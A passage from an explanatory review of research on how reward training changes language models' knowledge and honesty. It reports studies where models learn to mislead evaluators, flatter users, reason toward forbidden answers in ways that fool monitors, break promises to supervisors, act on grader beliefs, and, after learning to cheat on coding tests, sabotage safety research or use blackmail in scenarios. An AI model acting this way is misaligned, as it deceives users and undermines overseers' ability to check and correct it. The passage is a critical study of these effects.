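Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The often-quoted increases of 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. After training, the QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The APPS model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, yet the wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

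Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the RLHF-trained model's incorrect programs by training a probe on its activations. A similar probe had reached an AUROC of 99.3% (50% is chance) on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, their probe did little better than chance, even when they used a small neural network instead and tried many settings. This is possibly because the sleeper agent has a distinct internal state when its trigger appears, while a model that is simply mistaken about its program has no such state to detect.

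A later re-analysis of the code found a serious problem with the QuALITY results. The code cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o, given both the full and shortened passages, rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage during PPO. For most questions, then, the policy didn't have enough information to work out the answer, and the reward model had no passage to check it against, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

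The re-analysis repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 2 7B. Both the policy and the reward model saw the whole passage, and the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose to over 70% instead of staying around 50%. When the re-analysis went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy improved little beyond chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not appear. So the pattern depended on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

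The original researchers replied that they made the reward flawed on purpose, because real evaluators with limited time can't check a long passage either. They also said that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they never rewarded deception directly. Their reply is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of what happens when neither the model nor the evaluator can check the facts, but it gives little support to the claim that the effect arises in a standard RLHF pipeline, where developers would normally give the model the text it is being asked about.

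The re-analysis also didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it can't show that people would no longer be misled, and it didn't retrain with the task-specific reward or on APPS. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most of the problems were complete, so the APPS result is probably the more reliable of the two. It differs from the earlier experiments with leaky test suites, in which the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow. However, Wen and colleagues used only two simple tests, a much weaker check than those suites, and measured what people accepted.

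### Abandoned answers and missing ones

Before reward training, the QuALITY model was right on about half of the two-option questions, as it would be by guessing, and it usually hadn't seen the relevant text, so it had little knowledge to give up. Training made its guesses more persuasive, which may be harmful but isn't a conflict between knowledge and reward.

A similar problem affects Shapira and colleagues' measure of sycophancy, which counts any agreement with a user's false belief. They intend to exclude errors that the model would make anyway, but a model that already thinks Sydney is the capital would still count as sycophantic when it agrees. To separate the cases, one has to ask the plain question as well, both before and after training:

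| Plain question, before | Plain question, after | With the user's false claim, after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | The model abandons its answer when the user disagrees |
| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | The model's answer has changed for everyone |
| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | The model never gave the correct answer |

SycEval and the tests by Yao and colleagues exclude the bottom row because they count only questions that a model first answers correctly. Each checkpoint has its own set of such questions, so if training changes the plain answer from Canberra to Sydney, the question is no longer counted for the trained model. A sycophancy score can therefore stay the same, or even improve, while the model loses correct answers.

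## Is the knowledge lost, or only left unsaid?

Suppose a model used to name Canberra as Australia's capital but now answers Sydney, even when nobody suggests Sydney. Training may have erased the fact from the weights, or only suppressed it, meaning that the weights still hold the fact but the model no longer uses it to answer. A developer could probably restore a suppressed fact with a different prompt or a little training, but the model would have to relearn an erased one.

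### Looking for suppressed knowledge

| Test | Sign that the fact survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, or in another format | The model answers Canberra | Training may have suppressed the fact under every prompt that researchers try |
| Train a probe on the activations | The probe favours Canberra | The model may not use the information that the probe reads |
| Replace activations while the model runs | The answer changes to Canberra | The replacement may bring the answer with it |
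| Retrain the model briefly | Canberra returns faster than the model learns a new fact | Retraining may simply teach the fact again |

These tests can reveal knowledge that survives fine-tuning, but none can prove that a fact is gone. Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording alone can change a model's answers a great deal, so a model that answers Sydney to one neutral question about Australia's capital might answer Canberra to another.

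Probes can miss knowledge too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. So the near-chance result of Wen and colleagues' probe on wrong programs doesn't show that the model lacked relevant knowledge. A successful probe is also hard to interpret. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found directions in the activations that separate true from false statements across many domains, but suggests that they may have no effect on the model's output.

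Retraining is more informative if the new examples leave out the fact in question. If a developer retrains the model on the capitals of Canada and New Zealand and it then answers Canberra for Australia, the new examples can't have supplied that answer.

### An index of indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure this in language models. For each statement, they take the model's belief $p$, which is the probability it gives to the statement being true, and its claim $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

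$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|, \qquad r(p,y) = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the mean belief in the statements the model asserts, $\mu_0$ is the mean belief in those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts. The formula for $r$ is the ordinary correlation for the case where one variable is always 0 or 1.

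An honest speaker who believes four statements with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 asserts the first two and denies the others. The mean probability is 0.85 for the asserted statements ($\mu_1$) and 0.15 for the denied ones ($\mu_0$). The standard deviation of the four probabilities is 0.354 and $q$ is 0.5, so the correlation between belief and assertion is 0.99.

| Speaker | Claims, in the same order | Correlation | Index |
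|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Consistent liar | False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly agreeable | True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The honest speaker and the liar get the same score because both let their beliefs determine their claims. A low index can therefore mean either honesty or lying, and the sign of the correlation is needed to tell which. The index is undefined for a speaker who asserts everything, because there is no correlation to compute when the claims never vary.

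### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues compared two Llama models with versions of the same models trained by RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. Each model played a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices and asked about one feature. The researchers varied the information the assistant had about that feature of the cheapest product, and another language model classified the assistant's claim. The table gives the share of positive claims by Llama-3-8b.

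| What the assistant could see | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its false claims about missing features rose from 18.8% to 70.9%. Cramér's V, which measures the association between the facts and the claims on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

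Liang and colleagues emphasise that unfounded claims increased more when the assistant had no information than when it knew the feature was missing. The difference is statistically significant but small, so knowing the truth did little to stop this reward from increasing such claims. The log-odds of a positive claim rose by 3.0 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the final rates differ mostly because the starting rates did.

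They conclude that the model is less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it", because its measured beliefs stayed closer to the facts than its claims did. But the belief measure is itself an output of the model, the probability of the first token when it answers a multiple-choice question about the product. Training rewarded sales conversations, so it may have left multiple-choice answers largely unchanged. The result is best read as showing that the trained model could still give the right information when asked in a different format. This is evidence that the knowledge wasn't erased, but it doesn't show that the model privately believed one thing while saying another.

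The information was also in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can stop a model from reporting something it has just read, but not whether a model retains facts from pretraining after RLHF.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different set of scenarios, but I wouldn't read much into these values. All of those scenarios contained unfavourable information, so an honest model would believe and report the bad news every time, which leaves almost no variation to correlate.

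### Where a false suggestion takes over

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point inside a model at which a user's wrong answer displaces the right one. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. That average includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's answer displaced a correct one.

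To follow the answer through the network, they used the logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into answer probabilities as if the network ended there. At each layer, they scored the right answer and the user's answer from 0 for the least probable of the four options to 1 for the most probable.

In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, neither answer stood out in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the right answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if they had given one. With an opinion in the prompt, a strong preference for the right answer never formed. So "overridden" is slightly misleading, because the model didn't settle on Canberra and then change to Sydney. The logit lens might miss an early preference, though, since the first layers may hold it in a form that the output stage can't read.

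Wang and colleagues then copied activations between the two kinds of run. Activations from the neutral prompt reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and activations from the opinionated prompt raised agreement on neutral questions to 47%. The researchers made this swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the answer is nearly complete. The swap therefore shows that this layer carries the answer, as we would expect. A swap around layer 19 would have better tested where the conflict is decided.

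Both runs used the same weights, and the model could often answer correctly without the opinion, so the opinion hadn't erased the model's knowledge. The study didn't compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show whether training created this effect.

### Activations before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They paired a true statement with a false one, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's run on the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded which copies made the model call the false statement true. The results map where the model handles the fact.

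The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. These figures overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and maps that are mostly zeros correlate easily. Copying activations between the models is more informative. Base-model activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. The post-trained model could evidently still use the old representation of a fact and had developed new ones as well. The direction that separates true from false statements was also similar before and after post-training.

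Representations of sycophancy seem less stable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that sycophantic falsehoods were represented fairly similarly to other falsehoods in the base model it studied, and that post-training moved them further apart. A probe trained on ordinary false statements could therefore become worse at recognising sycophantic ones even if the model's knowledge hadn't changed. The representations also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents agreement on facts and agreement on opinions similarly, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keeps them more distinct.

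*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes the closest comparison of probes and answers. It asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. It measured performance as $d'$, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, where 0 is chance and a negative value means the order is reversed. Probes had a median $d'$ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near or below chance, and post-training lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average.

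The probes' success may not be evidence of suppressed knowledge. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes may only show that the texts differ. A probe trained on the newspaper articles even put the chat messages in the wrong order. Such a probe has learned what distinguishes one set of texts, which isn't the same as finding the model's opinion about who wrote them.

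Laubrock also tried a mild form of the recovery test by putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt. Answers improved in most conditions, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B on the chat messages, the base model scored 0.48 and the post-trained model scored −0.27.

Post-training can also bring out suppressed knowledge. On statements containing a negation, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training. In the two model families that were examined most closely and had a checkpoint from every stage, the decline on authorship occurred mainly during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, for example, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during that stage and ended at −0.44 after reinforcement learning. So the gap between what a probe can read and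 what a model answers need not come from a reward.

### Damage outside the rewarded task

Reward training can also harm abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Early RLHF researchers called this an "alignment tax". In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their RLHF-trained models had become worse at some standard language tests, and they reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

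More recent comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning does less harm to a model's performance on other tasks than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated this with dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

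The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment ($R^2$ = 0.96) and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights or activations was a much weaker predictor, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 in the image experiment, so a large internal change is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge.

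Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses. Suppose the base model answers "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 25%, "The capital is Canberra" 5% and "Sydney" 20%. Training with a reward that accepts any correct wording removes "Sydney" and leaves the others in proportion, at 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the base model of $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that always uses the third wording gives equally correct answers, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for 0/1 rewards and under some simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the starting one among those that always earn the reward.

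The proof measures the divergence in the direction used for the KL penalty, but forgetting tracked the divergence in the opposite direction slightly better (0.96 against 0.93). The experiments still support the general idea, because in the image task, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the base model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Lai and colleagues had instead attributed reinforcement learning's better retention to its penalties for wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a method that rewards the policy's correct responses and ignores its wrong ones, and it behaved much like GRPO. A method that penalised wrong responses from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that the main factor was training on the policy's own data, rather than the KL penalty or the method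 of calculating advantages.

*RL's Razor* used only correct rewards. If forgetting also increases with KL divergence when the reward is wrong, rewarding a model for naming Sydney as Australia's capital should leave most of its other geography knowledge intact. Overturning a confident answer should then damage other knowledge more than overturning a doubtful one, because it takes more KL divergence. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions.

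A lower benchmark score doesn't show whether an ability is lost or only harder to bring out. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) looked at whether the ability comes back, using models trained on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a separate test. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on that test reached 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning, then dropped to 9.0% as training continued. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 15.4%, reversing about three-quarters of the drop.

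The model's recovery fits suppression better than erasure, because it happened without any practice on the changed rule. But recovery failed when supervised fine-tuning had gone on for too long, so prolonged training may turn suppression into erasure. The accuracies are low, and for Qwen-2.5-7B the fall and recovery covered less than 3 percentage points. The damage came from too much supervised fine-tuning, not from a flawed reward.

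### The right answer with the wrong confidence

A model can keep a correct answer and still become poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers an 80% probability, it is right 80% of the time.

Even a perfect reward can spoil a model's calibration. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a model gives one answer a probability of 80%, and that answer is right 80% of the time. Sampling from those probabilities earns the reward 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while always giving the more probable answer earns it 80% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. The models in the chest-and-key games lost their calibration in a similar way.

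Confidence can also be lost or just hidden. Suppose training adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer the model favours. An 80% probability becomes 97% and a 60% probability becomes 92%. Both are now too high but still in the right order, and a developer who knew the size of the shift could subtract it. If training adds 10 instead, both probabilities exceed 99.9%. The developer could no longer tell from samples which answer was less certain, even though the exact probabilities still differ.

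Tian and others (2023) found that instruction-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with their base models. Du and colleagues, who cite this finding, looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which adjust how spread out a model's output probabilities are while barely favouring any particular token. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons probably don't explain the difference in confidence.

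Post-training can also change how strongly a model responds to stated odds. Laubrock told models what share of the texts came from an AI. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, for example, the log-odds of answering "AI" should rise by 1.4. The base models adjusted their answers by less than the stated odds justified, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs by more.

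## Does the model's reasoning change to fit a flawed reward?

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, training also reinforces the reasoning.

Suppose the model reasons before it names Australia's capital. In 60% of attempts, the reasoning is about where the parliament sits, and 5% of these end in Sydney. In the other 40%, the reasoning is about which city is best known, and 42.5% of these end in Sydney. Overall, Sydney gets the usual 20%. If the reward is 1 point higher for Sydney and β is 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the weight of every response that ends in Sydney by 7.4. Reasoning about the best-known city then appears in 65% of attempts, up from 40%, although nobody intended to reward it. When the reasoning is about the parliament, the answer is Sydney 28% of the time, up from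 5%.

Suppose the reward favours Sydney as the capital of Australia. A response that reasons from the country's best-known city can arrive at Sydney. A response that starts from the location of parliament, which points to Canberra, can end in Sydney only by ignoring or explaining away that first step, so its reasoning justifies an answer it didn't lead to. Both responses earn the same reward, and Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that training moves towards whichever kind is easiest to produce.

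Psychologists make a similar distinction about human reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) summarises how Kunda (1990) separated reasoning that aims to be accurate from reasoning with a "directional" goal, which aims to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. The second kind is usually called motivated reasoning.

### Arguing around an instruction

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the model to prefer one kind of answer and then, at test time, instructed it to prefer the opposite. In one of five settings, they rewarded the model for complying with 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench set. In the other four, the model chose between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, with a separate training run for each preference.

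The model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt. Howe and Carroll kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and updated the model on these pairs, for ten rounds. Apart from a penalty for wrong formatting, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning. They then tested the model on about 60 new prompts per setting, adding a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed the training. For instance, a model trained to choose immediate benefits was told to favour long-term value.

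In all five settings, the model followed the principles less as training went on, and it increasingly reinterpreted them to fit the answer it had learned to give. In one response, it chose the immediate benefit and played down the larger one, writing "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to change. The constitution never appeared in training, so the reward can't have taught the model to misread it. The model had learned to prefer certain answers, and it misread the principles when it had to reconcile them with those answers.

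Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 responses from one setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When the researchers grouped the ratings into low and high, Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the cutoff.

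That is good agreement, but the judge could also see the constitution. The rise in its scores closely tracked the fall in compliance, so the judge may have been partly penalizing the model for reaching a forbidden answer. The main prompt also asked the model to state what it thought was correct before working through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll told the model simply to follow the principles, it complied more often, and the trend usually remained but was weaker and less smooth. They ran each experiment once, so the results have no error bars.

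Motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor, a model that checks another model's output. Howe and Carroll gave a copy of Llama 3 8B that had not been fine-tuned the constitution and the trained model's final answer, with and without the reasoning. As the other model's training progressed, this monitor more often approved violations after reading the reasoning, even though it had caught them when it saw only the answer. Gemini made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 test prompts.

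Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that considers only the points in Sydney's favour, and writes them all down, is reasoning faithfully, but its reasoning is still motivated. More honest reporting therefore wouldn't solve this problem.

Motivated reasoning can also arise without a reward. According to Howe and Carroll, Chua and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on harmful responses led models to play down danger in their reasoning.

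### Summarising a claim the model rejects

Training can also change what a model takes its task to be. If a user asks for a summary of a document that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the summary should say Sydney, perhaps with a note that this is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write such "faithful" summaries, meaning summaries that are true to the source document.

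They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair are the same except that the central claim is true in one and false in the other. A judging model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful share on true claims} - \text{faithful share on false claims}.$$

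When asked directly for a summary, all the models tested summarized true documents faithfully more often than false ones, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The smallest gap belonged to a version of Tülu 3 8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning without safety data. This model was faithful only to the document with the true claim in 70 pairs and only to the one with the false claim in 35, so its gap reflects a net difference of 35 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing 66.7% of the false documents and about 99% of the true ones.

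The gap measures how much less often a model reports a claim faithfully when the claim is false. The pairs vary whether the claim is true, which is only a stand-in for what each model believes, though Zahraei and colleagues treat the difference as a conflict with the model's beliefs. The gap also doesn't measure how often a model is unfaithful overall. When Claude reasoned before summarising, it was faithful to only 10.3% of the false documents and only 42.4% of the true ones, so its gap was 32.1 points, almost the same as before.

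Preference-trained checkpoints had much larger gaps than supervised ones:

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Later training with a verifier did little to reverse this. The final Tülu models had gaps of 23.2 and 31.4 points.

On safety-related documents, Tülu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 6.2% of summaries after supervised fine-tuning and in 46.9% after DPO. Silent reversal was already a more common form of unfaithfulness than visible hedging before DPO, when hedging accounted for only 2.3% of summaries, although Zahraei and colleagues describe the change as a shift from hedging to silent reversal.

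To find the cause, the researchers ran the Tülu training themselves on Llama 3.1 8B, with and without safety data. Removing the safety data lowered the gap after DPO only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related documents but got slightly worse on factual and mathematical ones, so safety training explains only part of the effect. Rebuilding the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries of false documents were preferred had a larger effect, reducing the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

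The evidence doesn't show that the reward alone taught models to rewrite documents. Tülu's reward model preferred the faithful response in 78.6% of pairs on safety-related content, compared with 97.4% on subjective topics, although pairing the responses differently gave a different result. Zahraei and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preferences used in training.

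Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened some gaps, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's, which rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. In 96.7% of its reasoning on false safety-related documents, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. This may be motivated reasoning or a sincere mistake about what the user wanted. Reasoning seemed to help on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Seven models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts without reasoning and 17–42% with it.

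In these experiments, the model keeps its knowledge but applies it where the user asked for something else. If a document says Sydney is Australia's capital and the model's summary says Canberra, the model has named the real capital but misreported the document.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn to predict what the grader (whatever scores its responses) will reward, and choose its answers accordingly. This is hard to detect in ordinary tests because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model gives the same answers as one that tries to do what they want.

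In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which meant generating thousands of articles, memos and other texts written as if a claim were true, then training the model to predict them. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. The model is "reward-seeking" to the extent that the two copies' behaviour differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences.

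The documents have to describe the grader as disagreeing with someone else because models transfer preferences from one authority to another. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is the gap in log-odds, calculated from the percentages.

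| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after being told that the grader rewards completing the task. Most of the effect therefore came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. The model may have already assumed that the grader rewarded only task completion, which would explain this result, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

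A test involving falsified reports gave a similar pattern. For neutral choices of coding style, sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 tests. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. Results changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and EU law.

All the evidence about change during training comes from a single run, but tests of models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests give some independent support. On one coding-style test, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shifts were 2 and 15 points.

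A model's written reasoning may not show this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs that the model was aware of grading, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

### One model with two sets of assumptions

*RL creates split personas*, a blog post, suggests a different explanation, that reward training teaches a model to adopt, in each context, the values and beliefs that earn the most reward there. If some coding environments reward cheating, the model could learn that cheating is acceptable in general or only in complex coding tasks. Other environments would counteract the general lesson, but nothing would counteract the narrower one.

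Such a model could answer accurately when asked about a situation but act on a different assumption during a task. For example, it would name Canberra if asked directly for Australia's capital, but it might assume that the largest city counts as the capital if the task looked like a training quiz.

The post's main example comes from Anthropic's report on security incidents during testing. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its internet access was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. The author argues that training could encourage this mistake. If attacks in training sometimes earn a reward and never a penalty, the model gains nothing by concluding that its surroundings are real.

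The same argument suggests how motivated reasoning could arise. A well-behaved model would almost never write "I will now do something harmful", so training has hardly any such responses to reinforce. But the model might quite often write "this is only a simulation", which can justify many kinds of misbehaviour, and training could reinforce that reasoning. This is an example of the coverage problem from earlier sections.

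The author calls the hypothesis "far from being proven". The two accounts overlap, since Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context, but they differ in what should change the model's behaviour. If behaviour depended only on context, new information about the grader should have made little difference, so the o3 results favour grader prediction for those checkpoints. But a model can learn to give one-word answers whenever a prompt contains "banana" without any concept of a grader that rewards them.

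The author concedes that split personas don't explain why models mention graders more as training continues, and gives about a 30% chance that "the grader would want this" is itself a convenient excuse. A commenter on the post objects that, at least by the end of training, reasoning about the grader does seem to increase reward, so training could reinforce it for that reason alone.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

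Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in how it is measured, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat in coding environments also misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broader misbehavior emergent misalignment.

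Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt included hints about how to cheat. They then tested for misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two workplace scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour increased as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

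Learning to reward hack doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. According to a reply to the split-personas post, Anthropic's August risk report described training Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real reward hacks. The model became strongly reward-seeking but didn't show emergent misalignment.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could reduce the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude.

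Jose and Stastny also reproduced this result. One of their prompts included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Models trained with such prompts still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

A toy calculation shows how the same reward could have such different effects. Suppose the base model behaves like a conscientious programmer 95% of the time and like a habitual cheat 5% of the time. Without permission to exploit a faulty test, the conscientious programmer does so in 1% of attempts and the cheat in 80%. The cheat then produces 81% of the rewarded exploits, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces the cheat. With permission, the conscientious programmer might use the exploit in 50% of attempts. If the cheat's rate stays at 80%, its share of the rewarded exploits falls to 8%. The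 reward no longer conflicts with what the model understands the user to want, so earning it doesn't require a dishonest character.

Not every study has found that inoculation prompting helps. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) in which it made no measurable difference. Jose and Stastny adapted two of their misbehaviour tests from that study, so the conflicting results may come from the models or the training environments, but nobody seems to have identified the cause.

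Jose and Stastny tried to change a model's understanding of reward hacking before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described it as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them. The difference had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest their test can give with so few runs.

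They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of replacing it. In a comparison experiment, the trained model did pick up particular ethical views from documents that linked them to reward hacking, so the method seems better at creating associations than at overriding them. The o3 results rely on the same method, so they should also be read with some caution. A preference for a certain coding style is probably easy to implant, but a claim that the grader rewards dishonesty may conflict with much that the model has already learned.

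The benefit of inoculation prompting may also be smaller than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could behave well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt resembled their training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 examples of an assistant answering personal questions with details that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used in those 90 examples. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to almost zero in most runs. When the test prompt also included the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even a test prompt with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes brought the behaviour back.

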